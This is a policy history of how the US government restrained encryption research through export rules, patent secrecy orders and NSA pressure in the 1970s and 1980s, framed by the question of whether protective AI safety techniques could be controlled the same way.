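# Encryption as a munition, and whether protective AI research could be controlled the same way

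## What it means to control a protective technique as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the 1970s to the late 1990s, the United States government treated it much like a weapon. Researchers received warnings about publishing on it, defence agencies had secrecy orders placed on patent applications for it, and the State Department kept it on the list of arms that could not be exported without a licence. A graduate student challenged that listing in Bernstein v. United States. A government could try something similar today with the methods that keep artificial intelligence systems safe. Whether that would work, or be wise, depends partly on how a purely protective technique came to count as a weapon and which laws the government used to control it.

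### Encryption and interception

Shifting each letter of the word ATTACK three places along the alphabet gives DWWDFN. The method is shifting letters, and the key is the number three. A recipient who knows both can shift the letters back. Someone who intercepts the message and guesses the method can find the key by trying at most 25 shifts. This crude form of code-breaking takes a few minutes with a pencil.

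Modern ciphers scramble messages far more thoroughly, and their keys are long strings of bits, the ones and zeros that computers use. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. The Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data, had a 56-bit key, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). A key of that length has about 72 quadrillion possible values. Code-breakers can avoid trying them all by finding a flaw in the method that rules most keys out, or by stealing the key. They cannot read the message if the method is sound, the key is long and its owner is careful.

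In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) both intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980), in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, described how telegraph companies gave the Army's signals agency, and later the NSA, access to most telegrams entering or leaving the country, coded or not. The arrangement began in 1945 and lasted thirty years. Such collection is worthwhile only if people send their messages in plain text or in breakable codes.

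A cipher can do harm, from the listener's point of view, without damaging anything. If a rival army adopts a strong one, the listener can still intercept its messages but can't read them. The listener loses its warning of attacks, its view of the other side's negotiating position and whatever else the messages used to reveal. Selling a good cipher abroad then looks rather like selling armour plate abroad. Defence agencies already thought this way about other equipment that only shields its owner. In 1963, for example, the Patent Office put a secrecy order on radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft, and it left the order in place until 1975, more than four years after the Air Force had declassified the tiles.

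The problem with this reasoning is that the cipher that hides a rival army's messages also protects an American bank from thieves and foreign spies. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, conceded in a January 1979 speech that private work on codes might advance the field in ways that served both public and private interests, but he insisted that the country could not ignore the agency's concerns about it. Control therefore meant weighing one loss against another, which outsiders were badly placed to do. When *Science* asked Inman what level of encryption the NSA would like Americans to be allowed to use, he declined to answer.

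### Four powers that are easy to confuse

A government that wants to restrain a technique mostly has to restrain information about it. The House committee's report has a homely example in ship's paint. During the Second World War the US Navy had a copper-based paint that let its vessels stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed, where before they had to dock every six months or so. A Navy patent lawyer testified in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of it and defy them to work out the recipe in any reasonable time. A patent application for the paint would still deserve secrecy, in his view, because the application "is a book which tells the complete story." (The Navy later developed another paint for the same purpose and advertised it for commercial licensing, with no secrecy order at all. What counts as dangerous to disclose has varied a good deal with the agency and the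 decade.)

Four federal powers apply to information of this kind. The comparison below draws mostly on *National Security Controls and Scientific Information* (Relyea, 1982), a brief for Congress that Relyea updated in August 1983, and the House committee's findings on patents.

| Power | Whose information it binds | What triggers it | Does a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information the government owns, produces or controls | An authorised official decides that disclosure could damage national security | The governing order creates no right to sue; appeals inside the government end with the President |
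| Born-secret rule | Anyone's, if it concerns nuclear weapons or certain nuclear material | No decision at all: the restriction applies from the moment the information exists | Yes, if the government asks a judge to stop a publication |
| Secrecy order | That of anyone who applies for a US patent | A defence agency's opinion that granting the patent would harm national security | Appeals go to the Secretary of Commerce; courts hear claims for compensation; by 1980 no court had reviewed whether an order was justified |
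| Export control | That of anyone who sends a controlled item or its technical data abroad, or shares the data with a foreign national at home | The item's place on a control list, or a government letter to one company | Very little for the listing itself; constitutional challenges such as Bernstein have reached the courts |

The born-secret rule comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress overhauled in 1954. It covers information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. This information stays restricted unless the government decides to release it. Executive officials have long maintained that the rule applies even to private people who work out such information themselves, though Relyea noted some doubt about whether Congress intended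 this. The best-known test was inconclusive. In 1979 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, even though the article drew on public sources. The court lifted the injunction after a newspaper published similar material.

A secrecy order is narrower, because the process starts only when an inventor files for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows a worrying application to the defence agencies. If one of them objects, the Commissioner of Patents must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. As the law stood in 1983, an inventor who deliberately published anyway risked a $10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both. The agency's opinion that disclosure would be "detrimental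 to the national security" is enough, a standard that the House committee thought harder to check than the one for classification.

Export control is the widest of the four, and the oddest to apply to ideas. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover munitions, legally defined as whatever is on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civil and military uses. Both also cover technical data, meaning the information someone needs to design, make or use a controlled item. Under both, telling a foreigner this information counts as an export even within the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. In February 1980, days before a small international meeting on magnetic bubble devices, a type of computer memory, the Commerce Department told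 the American Vacuum Society that talking to foreign participants counted as exporting technical data. The society withdrew its invitations to scientists from Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union. Chinese scientists could come if they signed a promise not to pass on what they learned to nationals of 18 countries, including China.

According to the National Research Council, the Export Control Act of 1949 largely exempted export control rulemaking from judicial review, including decisions about which items to control.

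### Why officials could not simply classify a professor's cipher

Cryptology, the study of making and breaking codes, is among the subjects the government may classify. But officials who disliked a professor's new cipher could not simply classify it, and the same limit applies today.

Ordinary classification rests on an executive order, which is a president's instruction to the executive branch. The current one is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It remains in force: the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, described it as the source of the classification rules in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). An official may classify information under the order only if four conditions hold:

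- The official has the authority to classify.
- The United States government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
- The information falls within a listed category, such as cryptology or weapons systems.
- The official expects disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The professor's cipher does not meet the second condition. The order includes the same limit in its definition of "information", so a cipher somebody devises at home is not "information" under the order. Its penalties apply only to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, so they do not cover someone who has never dealt with an agency. A separate clause forbids classifying basic research that has no clear relation to national security.

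Jimmy Carter's 1978 order stated explicitly that officials could not classify the product of non-government research unless it drew on classified information that the researcher had already seen, or the government acquired a property interest in it. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order left that sentence out, and Relyea noticed that this made room for a new argument. If private technical data needs an export licence, then it is arguably "under the control" of the government, and officials can therefore classify it. He thought it unlikely that they could do so without infringing the First and Fifth Amendments. The present order keeps the same phrase and defines 47 terms but does not define "control", so the argument is still available, though it looks weak. The order comes closest to explaining the word in its definition of records, which mentions papers that a sponsoring agency controls under a contract,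 licence, certificate or grant. That sounds more like work the government has commissioned or paid for than a permit to ship something overseas.

Officials can, however, clearly impose secrecy on federally funded research. A grantee who believes a result needs classifying must send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Many professors depend on federal grants, so the protection is weaker in practice than the rule suggests.

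In his 1978 interview with *Science*, which the House committee reprinted in part, Inman explained that the government could classify work at universities and private firms only as far as the patent and export laws allowed. He indicated that he would like the kind of authority over codes that the Atomic Energy Commission had over atomic bombs. He did not get it, and the agencies worked with the laws they had.

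Those laws fitted badly, because the same device could be open to control or free of it depending on whether its inventor wanted a patent. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin's Milwaukee campus, invented a device for encrypting messages, and in October 1977 the university applied for a patent on it through a linked foundation. Six months later, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), Davida received a letter invoking the Invention Secrecy Act. Inman later remarked that no question of a secrecy order would have come up if Davida had chosen to publish in academic journals.

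### Protective AI techniques, and the question in two parts

In the rest of this report, a protective AI technique is a method meant to keep an AI system behaving as intended or to make it resist misuse and attack.

Alignment training is one protective technique. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The effect is stored in the first model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

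Another is an interpretability tool, which is used to examine a model's internal signals for signs of what the model is doing. A researcher might record these signals while the model processes statements known to be true or false, then fit a simple statistical test to tell the two apart. If the test also works on new material, it can flag answers that the model represents as false.

The third is a misuse filter, a smaller model that reads each request and draft answer and blocks any that would, for example, help someone grow a dangerous pathogen.

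Any of these can exist as a scientific paper, as source code, or as weights, and the law may treat those forms differently. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, export control lists deal with AI under the headings of software and technology. If the lists covered a filter at all, its code would count as software and the instructions for building it as technology. Neither heading depends on whether the item protects or harms. Export controls have already covered whole AI models once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required the developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to two of its models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this step unprecedented. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June.

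Whether the government could legally control protective AI techniques as it once controlled encryption depends on which of the four powers cover them, and in which form, and on whether the Constitution would let the government stop a researcher from publishing. Even if it could, the history of encryption controls might not give it a good reason to try, since agencies hold many powers that they would be foolish to use. Both kinds of technique protect people, but that alone doesn't make encryption a precedent for AI. Officials wanted to control ciphers because a good one in foreign hands took away intelligence that the United States was already collecting. Anyone who cites that precedent for AI needs to identify a comparable loss from a rival having better-behaved AI systems.

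## How the NSA tried to restrain academic cryptography, 1975 to 1982

At the start of the 1970s, almost everyone in the United States who could design a good cipher worked for the government or under its oversight. Within ten years, professors and graduate students were publishing ciphers in ordinary journals. NSA officials tried to slow this change by bargaining over a national standard, commenting on grant applications, drafting a new law and finally asking researchers to show them papers before publishing.

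### The dispute over the Data Encryption Standard

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) grew out of banking. In 1971 Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM how to secure transactions from a cash-dispensing terminal. IBM already had a suitable cipher, Lucifer, designed by its researcher Horst Feistel. Meanwhile the National Bureau of Standards, which set standards for the government's computers, wanted one cipher for all unclassified federal data. It invited designs from the public in 1973 and again in 1974, and asked the NSA to judge them. According to the NSA's own top-secret history of the Cold War, since partly declassified, the first submissions were so disappointing that the agency began work on its own cipher. Then an NSA official learned that Walter Tuchman of IBM was adapting Lucifer for general use. The agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked on the design with him.

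Some NSA officials did not want to help, because a good public cipher could end up with foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was tapping American government and defence-industry telephone calls on a large scale, which was a reason to improve protection at home. Once the agency had decided to help, officials wanted a cipher that could be broken only by trying every possible key, known as a brute-force attack, and a key just short enough for a very rich attacker to do this. They also hoped that a single dominant standard would drive out competing ciphers and leave them fewer to worry about.

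The NSA helped IBM strengthen the method while pressing it to shorten the key. The key was 64 bits long, the NSA asked for 48, and the two compromised on 56. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key, according to the National Research Council. A brute-force search would find a 48-bit key 256 times faster than a 56-bit one.

The Bureau proposed the cipher as a standard in 1975. Critics, including Stanford electrical engineering professor Martin Hellman and his student Whitfield Diffie, soon attacked its short 56-bit key. Whether the key was long enough depended on how much a purpose-built code-breaking machine would cost. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) records estimates from an August 1976 workshop. Bureau officials calculated that a search on their existing machines would take 17,000 years. Most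 participants thought that someone could build a special machine within two to ten years for $10 million to $12 million, and that it would then take six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day.

Everyone overestimated what a machine to break DES would eventually cost. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* (NIST is the Bureau's present name), a large network of computers found a DES key in about five months in 1997. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for about $130,000 that found a key in four and a half days on average. Still, most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted had judged DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years, and no one broke it publicly for twenty.

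A separate dispute concerned the cipher's design. DES repeatedly replaces small groups of bits using fixed tables called S-boxes, and IBM would not publish all the criteria it had used to choose the entries. IBM said the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive information that the agency's tests had turned up. Some academics suspected a trapdoor, a hidden flaw that would let the NSA read DES messages at will.

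Some of the NSA's suggestions seem to have protected DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack few people then knew about, which is nearly the opposite of what critics suspected. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares how the encrypted versions differ. Patterns that turn up more often than they should reveal part of the key, and well-chosen tables in the cipher even those patterns out. Academics published the attack only around 1990, and publishing IBM's design criteria in 1977 might have revealed it to them and to foreign code-makers much sooner. The secrecy had a sound purpose, but it left outsiders unable to tell whether the NSA had repaired DES or added a trapdoor.

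The Senate committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design and that it had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient." Inman, the NSA's director, went further in 1979 and called the charge that his agency had weakened DES "totally false." Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, judged this misleading at best, citing the declassified history of the bargaining over the key. That seems fair, since the NSA did weaken DES by getting its key shortened, although it did not build in a trapdoor.

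The NSA preferred not to say, even internally, whether it could break DES. An NSA history of communications security from 1981, which the U.S. Department of Defense has released, records that analysts had found no attack better than trying every key. Its author answered the question of whether the NSA could do that with "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." Either a yes or a no would have helped other countries judge the strength of their own codes.

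### Joseph Meyer's letter

While this argument went on, academics made a much bigger advance. With an ordinary cipher, two people must agree on a secret key before they can write to each other, and governments put great effort into delivering keys safely. In November 1976 Diffie and Hellman published "New Directions in Cryptography", the first public account of public-key encryption. In such a system each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to them, and keeps a second, private key that unscrambles it. Two strangers can then communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key.

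Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced a practical version in 1977, known as RSA after their initials. It works because a computer can easily multiply two very large prime numbers but has great difficulty recovering them from the product. *Scientific American* described RSA that August, and the inventors received 7,000 requests for a technical report they offered to anyone who sent a stamped envelope.

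The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to classified information. But according to another internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, it regarded their technique as already classified. This view had no legal effect on the professors because the government did not own or control their work.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. Meyer pointed out that the State Department's arms-export rules, the ITAR, covered encryption. He argued that the IEEE needed government approval before it published many of the papers planned for a symposium at Cornell University in October, and he warned that it and the authors might otherwise face prosecution. He named no researchers but listed the journal issues in which Hellman's articles had appeared. "These modern weapons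 technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect," he concluded. Meyer was a member of the IEEE and had given only his home address, but reporters from *Science* soon found out where he worked.

Hellman took the letter to John Schwartz, Stanford's lawyer, and explained that he had tried to keep out of the NSA's way by asking which areas of research to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. To Schwartz, the executive order on classification and the Atomic Energy Act did not seem to prevent anyone from publishing unclassified research on codes. The Arms Export Control Act might, if giving a talk counted as exporting arms, but a prosecution on that basis might fail under the First Amendment, a difficulty the Justice Department's own lawyers also raised in 1978. Schwartz therefore thought that Hellman could lawfully publish, though he noted that at least one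 person, Meyer, disagreed. Hellman later recalled being told, less formally, that Stanford would defend him, but that if a court found him guilty, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you."

Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at Cornell. Schwartz advised against it because the university might have trouble justifying their legal bills, since they were not Stanford employees, and because a long court case would be harder on a young researcher than on a tenured professor. At first they still wanted to speak, but after talking to their families they agreed to let Hellman present their work. They stood beside him on the stage when he did so on 10 October 1977, and the government took no action.

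Meyer's letter, based on his own reading of a vague rule, is not known to have stopped any paper, but it kept two students from giving their own talks and led several universities to consult their lawyers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that Meyer had acted on his own and that no NSA official had prompted him. The NSA's history gives the same account but adds that, before he "took matters into his own hands," Meyer had been promoting the same use of the arms rules inside the agency, where it was one of several options under discussion.

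The committee also rejected the charge that the government had harassed researchers, but it accepted that vague federal rules had created uncertainty that was bad for creative research.

### Who should pay for research on codes

The NSA could also influence cryptographers less openly, through their funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that pays for much of the basic research in American universities, had supported Hellman's work and, with the Office of Naval Research, RSA. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to the National Academies' report of that year, traced the dispute to 1975, when an NSF grantee asked whether only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for such a restriction.

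In the spring of 1977 two NSA officials, David Boak and Cecil Corry, visited the foundation to ask for closer coordination. According to the NSA, they met John Pasta, head of the foundation's division of mathematical and computer research, who believed academic freedom was at stake and refused to give the agency any control over grants. According to Wallerstein, the foundation agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for review but warned that it would not accept an objection without reasons. The two accounts are compatible, because the foundation could let the NSA read and comment on proposals and still fund the ones it objected to.

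Reviewing grant proposals did not always alert the NSA to sensitive research. The agency had reviewed Rivest's application before he and his colleagues invented RSA, but returned it without comment because the wording was too general to reveal any danger. Inman later visited the Office of Naval Research and obtained its promise to coordinate future grants of this kind with the NSA.

The Senate committee concluded in April 1978 that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to refuse grants, although some NSA officials had expressed concern about particular ones. In July and August 1980, Inman wrote to the foundation about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He warned that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and he suggested that both men seek NSA support instead. Adleman protested because he feared his work would be classified. His fear was reasonable because,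 as the National Research Council pointed out, the NSA was offering to take over all funding of unclassified cryptography, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy.

The foundation approved Adleman's grant that December on the condition that he immediately report any result that might need classifying and hold back publication for up to sixty days while the government decided. MIT objected to this wording in Rivest's grant, saying it was unnecessary because the institute already sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides agreed on new language, and Rivest received his money in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter. The White House settled the wider question by letting both the foundation and the NSA fund cryptography. Hellman was one of the first to apply to the NSA's new programme.

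In the recorded cases, the NSA's interest brought delays and extra conditions, but the researchers got their grants. These cases may understate the NSA's influence, because a funding agency seldom has to explain why it rejected a proposal. The record is also thinner for the military agencies, which had less reason than the NSF to resist the NSA.

### Inman's argument

Inman became director the week Meyer sent his letter, and he began by asking his senior staff for options. One camp argued for doing nothing because any public dispute would remind other countries how weak their codes were and prompt them to buy better machines. The other options were to seek a new law or to ask researchers and companies to cooperate voluntarily.

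Inman first sought a new law, and his lawyers drafted a bill to create a U.S. Cryptologic Board that could restrict the spread of sensitive work on codes for up to five years. Anyone who defied the board would have risked five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The bill never became law. President Carter was moving in the opposite direction and had just given the Commerce Department responsibility for protecting sensitive information unrelated to defence.

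The NSA was left with persuasion. In January 1979, Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director, to an association of military communications specialists. He argued that the uncontrolled spread of information about codes put broad national interests in serious danger. He pointed out that the NSA would hardly still be intercepting communications if it did not "at least occasionally enjoy some cryptanalytic successes." He accepted that the government might have to leave most research alone and act only in the most difficult cases, and he asked academics to discuss the problem with him.

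The 1981 internal history, which the U.S. Department of Defense released, explains more fully how a journal paper could do damage. If first-class American mathematicians and engineers studied codes deeply, especially how to break them, they would probably educate the countries whose messages the NSA was reading, and those countries might improve their codes. Less probably, somebody might publish a method that worked against American codes. Wallerstein added that governments keep code equipment for a very long time. A published breakthrough could shorten the life of American machines that dated from shortly after the Second World War and were still in use in 1982, as well as others that the NSA was designing to last until 2030.

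This is a serious argument. If the NSA lost a source this way, it could not complain publicly, because doing so would confirm that it had been reading the messages. But the same secrecy meant that nobody outside the agency could check whether or how often this had happened.

Inman also misjudged who needed encryption. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that governments were the main buyers in the 1970s and that "the only other people early on" were drug dealers, so the academics' interest puzzled him. On visits to Berkeley, Stanford and elsewhere, he learned that the academics were trying to protect the growing number of commercial computers, a problem the NSA had not yet noticed. A study for the U.S. Department of Commerce (1981) stated that soldiers and diplomats were no longer the only people with a major legitimate need for good cryptography, and gave protecting electronic payments and trade secrets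 as examples of other needs.

The damage was smaller than Inman had feared because other countries were slow to adopt the new ciphers. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he recalled. By 2014 he had largely come to agree with Hellman. He said that, given the choice again, he would have asked how quickly the researchers could make strong systems available to protect companies as well as the government.

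### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman recalled the first hour of his visit to Berkeley as "a dialogue of the deaf." Then Michael Heyman, a university vice chancellor, asked his colleagues what they would do if the admiral was telling the truth and national security really was at risk. The conversation improved, and the faculty proposed finding a mediator both sides could trust. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, took on the job with money from the NSF, and in 1980 it set up the Public Cryptography Study Group.

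The group's nine members were university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists whom professional societies had nominated. The participants included Hellman and George Davida, the Wisconsin professor whose encryption device had been under a secrecy order for part of 1978.

They first considered requiring every author to submit papers on cryptography to the NSA. They rejected this, partly because they could not tell how much secrecy the country needed. None of them had sought or received a security clearance for the work, so they had accepted, as a working hypothesis, that some restraint was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

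Under the recommended plan, the NSA would consult the professional societies about which subjects to cover, then invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. It would return each paper promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Taking part and complying were both voluntary, so an author who lost the appeal could still publish.

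Hellman voted for the plan. Davida alone voted against it and wrote a minority report. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that was directly useful in a working system. He feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the government would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. His fears had some basis, since the NSA's history describes the result as "a procedure for prior restraint". Prior restraint is the legal term for a government bar on publication, which a voluntary scheme was meant to avoid.

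In practice the scheme was mild. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases to the authors' satisfaction. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the NSA had asked for only a few changes over the years and had apparently not discouraged academic work in the long run.

The NSA was less content. It disliked the precedent and thought that reviewing a paper already submitted to a journal was risky. Above all, it worried that a "blockbuster", a paper reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through as more people entered the field. A voluntary scheme could do little to prevent that. It would have been hard to prevent even under a compulsory scheme, because academics talk about their results long before they write them up. Hellman guessed that researchers barred from publishing would "give 100 talks before they submit it for publication."

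Accounts differ on how the scheme ended. The National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996, but Inman remembered that it ran for a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. It may have survived on paper after most authors stopped using it. Wallerstein attributed its success to the conditions of the time. In 1982 the field consisted of a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. They published fewer than 100 papers a year, few of which caused any difficulty, and the agency reviewing them understood the subject as well as they did. Wallerstein noted that other areas of science lacked these features. Cryptography soon outgrew some of them too, which makes the scheme's decline easy to understand.

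The National Academies' 1982 report on the wider question of secrecy in science recommended limits on the use of contract clauses to control scientific information. It concluded, in the National Research Council's summary, that a policy of "security through secrecy" would discourage research and weaken American technology until security itself suffered. Even Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the theft of parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter showed how badly weak encryption outside government could hurt national security.

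### The British discovery

GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, had invented public-key encryption before Stanford and MIT did. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that such a system was possible. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found what was essentially RSA, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found the method of agreeing on keys that is now named after Diffie and Hellman. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997. AirVectors' *Modern Cryptology*, an online history of ciphers, calls it the "shadow history" of the subject. The NSA's history doesn't name GCHQ, but it acknowledges that "the cryptologic community" had discovered the RSA technique about five years before Rivest's paper and still regarded it as secret.

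The secret therefore lasted about four years for RSA and two for the Diffie-Hellman method. Diffie and Hellman found their method without any hint of the British work. Computers were starting to exchange data over long distances, and their users needed a way to agree on keys with people they had never met. Keeping the answer secret did not remove that need, and outsiders kept trying to meet it.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for much longer. IBM and the NSA knew of it by the mid-1970s, but academics didn't publish it until about fifteen years later, even though anyone could study DES and its unexplained tables during that time. Two cases from one field aren't enough to establish why, but demand was probably part of the reason. Banks and computer companies wanted a way to exchange keys, while few people outside the intelligence agencies had any practical use for a better attack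 on DES.

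## Secrecy orders on patent applications

While Inman was persuading academics to show the NSA their papers voluntarily, the agency already had a compulsory power over any of them who wanted a patent. In April 1978 it used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to have secrecy orders placed on two encryption devices on or about the same day. Both orders had been rescinded by October, after the inventors' side complained publicly. Defence agencies still use the Act heavily, though the NSA now rarely does.

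### From filing to secrecy

Congress first allowed secrecy orders in 1917, but only in wartime. By 1951 a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the orders left over from the Second World War and allow those inventions to be published, so Congress extended the power into peacetime.

An inventor needs permission to file for a patent abroad until six months after filing in the United States, so filing abroad first is not a way to avoid a secrecy order. This gives the defence agencies about six months to object.

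Staff at the Patent Office screen every application. In 1980 a unit of about 30 professionals and 20 clerks, known informally as "the secret group", compared each one with lists of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supplied. The most recent list the public can read dates from 1971. It includes solar photovoltaic generators, inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare, according to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor 2026). The government released a 2009 version with almost everything blacked out, so inventors have no good way to check in advance whether their work is on the list.

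When an application matches the list, an agency with a property interest in the invention can obtain an order if it thinks disclosure "might" harm national security. For other inventions, a defence agency must conclude that disclosure "would" do so. The Patent Office cannot refuse either kind of request, but it can try to persuade the agency to drop it. In 1979 the agencies withdrew 15 orders after the Office supplied information such as proof of earlier publication, according to testimony to the House Committee on Government Operations.

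Few patent applications receive secrecy orders. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 orders. Of the applications placed under orders, 200 arrived with classification markings because they came from the government or its contractors, and the other 43 had no markings.

An inventor who has never taken government money or seen a classified document can still receive a secrecy order. *Invention Secrecy*, an online collection of records from the Federation of American Scientists, stresses that the Act covers applications that a private person or company produced and owns outright. Officials call orders on such applications "John Doe" orders.

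The order forbids the inventor from disclosing the invention to anyone who did not already know about it. Besides the fine and prison term, an inventor who breaks it can lose the patent application and, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, any claim to compensation. The order applies to the invention's subject matter, so even if the inventor drops the application, it continues until the government lifts it or lets it lapse.

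Even a short order can do lasting damage. David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, devised a rubber-based explosive in 1939 and filed for a patent in 1955, when the United Mine Workers union was interested in financing its production. A secrecy order from March 1956 to April 1957 barred him from describing the explosive to anyone new, and the deal fell through. When the House committee reported in 1980, Moore was 102 and still did not know which agency had requested the order.

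Other orders last for decades. Under the Act, orders stayed in force without yearly review during a national emergency and for six months afterward. President Truman had declared an emergency in December 1950, so yearly review did not apply until March 1979. When the agencies then reviewed their old orders, they renewed 3,300, including three that the NSA sponsored on applications from the 1930s. Orders have sometimes lasted a long time even with yearly review. Gerald Ross applied in October 1977 for a patent on a way to defeat radar jamming and received it in June 2014, as Aftergood (2014) reported in *Invention Secrecy Orders Reach a 20 Year High*.

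### Getting an order lifted, or getting paid

An inventor who objects must first petition for the order's removal, which in practice means persuading the agency that asked for it. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce only if the petition is refused. Only three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and each time the government lifted the order before the Secretary had to decide. Most inventors had little to argue with because they did not know what the agency feared. The armed services had also made orders harder to remove than to impose, since any one of the three could request an order but all three had to agree to end it.

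FAS (2013) thought John Doe orders were particularly open to challenge on free-speech grounds, but said that nobody seemed to have challenged one in court on those grounds.

Inventors can claim compensation for the government's use of an invention or for the harm the secrecy order causes. Otto Halpern, who had worked at MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory, invented a way to hide objects from radar. The Patent Office told him in 1951 that only the secrecy order was keeping him from getting a patent, and he sued in 1956. The government replied that he could not sue until the order ended, and that a trial would reveal military secrets. In *Halpern v. United States*, a federal appeals court decision, Waterman (1958) rejected both arguments. He held that the trial judge could hear the case behind closed doors if that was safe, because otherwise inventors' rights would exist "only at the mercy of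 government officials." Halpern settled for $305,000 in about 1959, the year his order ended.

The House Committee on Government Operations called inventors' right to compensation for secrecy orders "more illusory than real." It counted 29 claims filed with the Defense Department between 1945 and 1980, about one for every thousand orders the department's patent board had requested. The department had denied ten of the claims and settled eight, five of those only after the inventor went to court.

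Much of the difficulty in getting compensation is proving a loss. Inventors usually show what an invention is worth by pointing to customers, investors or licensees, but a secrecy order forbids them to approach any. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the Court of Claims accepted that lost financing and blocked demonstrations could count as damage, but the inventor recovered nothing because his evidence was too speculative. Defence agencies also argued that an order caused no loss if the government was the only potential buyer and chose not to use the invention. In one of the more recent cases, two inventors sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000.

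### George Davida's stream cipher

Davida's device used a stream cipher, which turns a key into a long run of random-looking bits called a keystream. The cipher flips the message bits wherever the keystream has a 1. If the message is 1011 and the keystream is 0110, the result is 1101. The recipient generates the same keystream and flips the same bits back.

The cipher is secure only if nobody else can predict the keystream. One easy way to generate bits is a shift register, a row of bits that moves along one place at each step while a simple sum of some of them supplies the new bit. A shift register alone is too predictable, because an eavesdropper with a short sample of its output can solve the equations that generate it. Davida's patent combined a shift register with a non-linear feedback circuit, according to a reader's comment on the blog Schneier on Security (2021). The added circuit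 makes those equations much harder to solve.

Davida received the secrecy order by post on 21 April 1978, as did one of his graduate students and the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which had filed the application. The order included no reason, end date or explanation of how to appeal.

Howard Bremer, the foundation's patent counsel, sent the paperwork to a colleague that July as president of the Society of University Patent Administrators (1978). The printed form required recipients to warn anyone to whom they had already revealed a significant part of the invention, except foreigners. Recipients were not to tell those foreigners about the order, but had to report their names and addresses to the Patent Office. An accompanying permit allowed the inventor to discuss the work with federal officials, and with people of "known loyalty and discretion" who were helping to develop it for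 the government.

These instructions suited a defence contractor much better than a university. Davida told the House committee that he first heard of the order by telephone, and that several students waiting in his office overheard the call. His department's secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a proposal to the National Science Foundation. He did not want to involve colleagues by naming them. He also worried that he might have to prove he had not leaked his own report.

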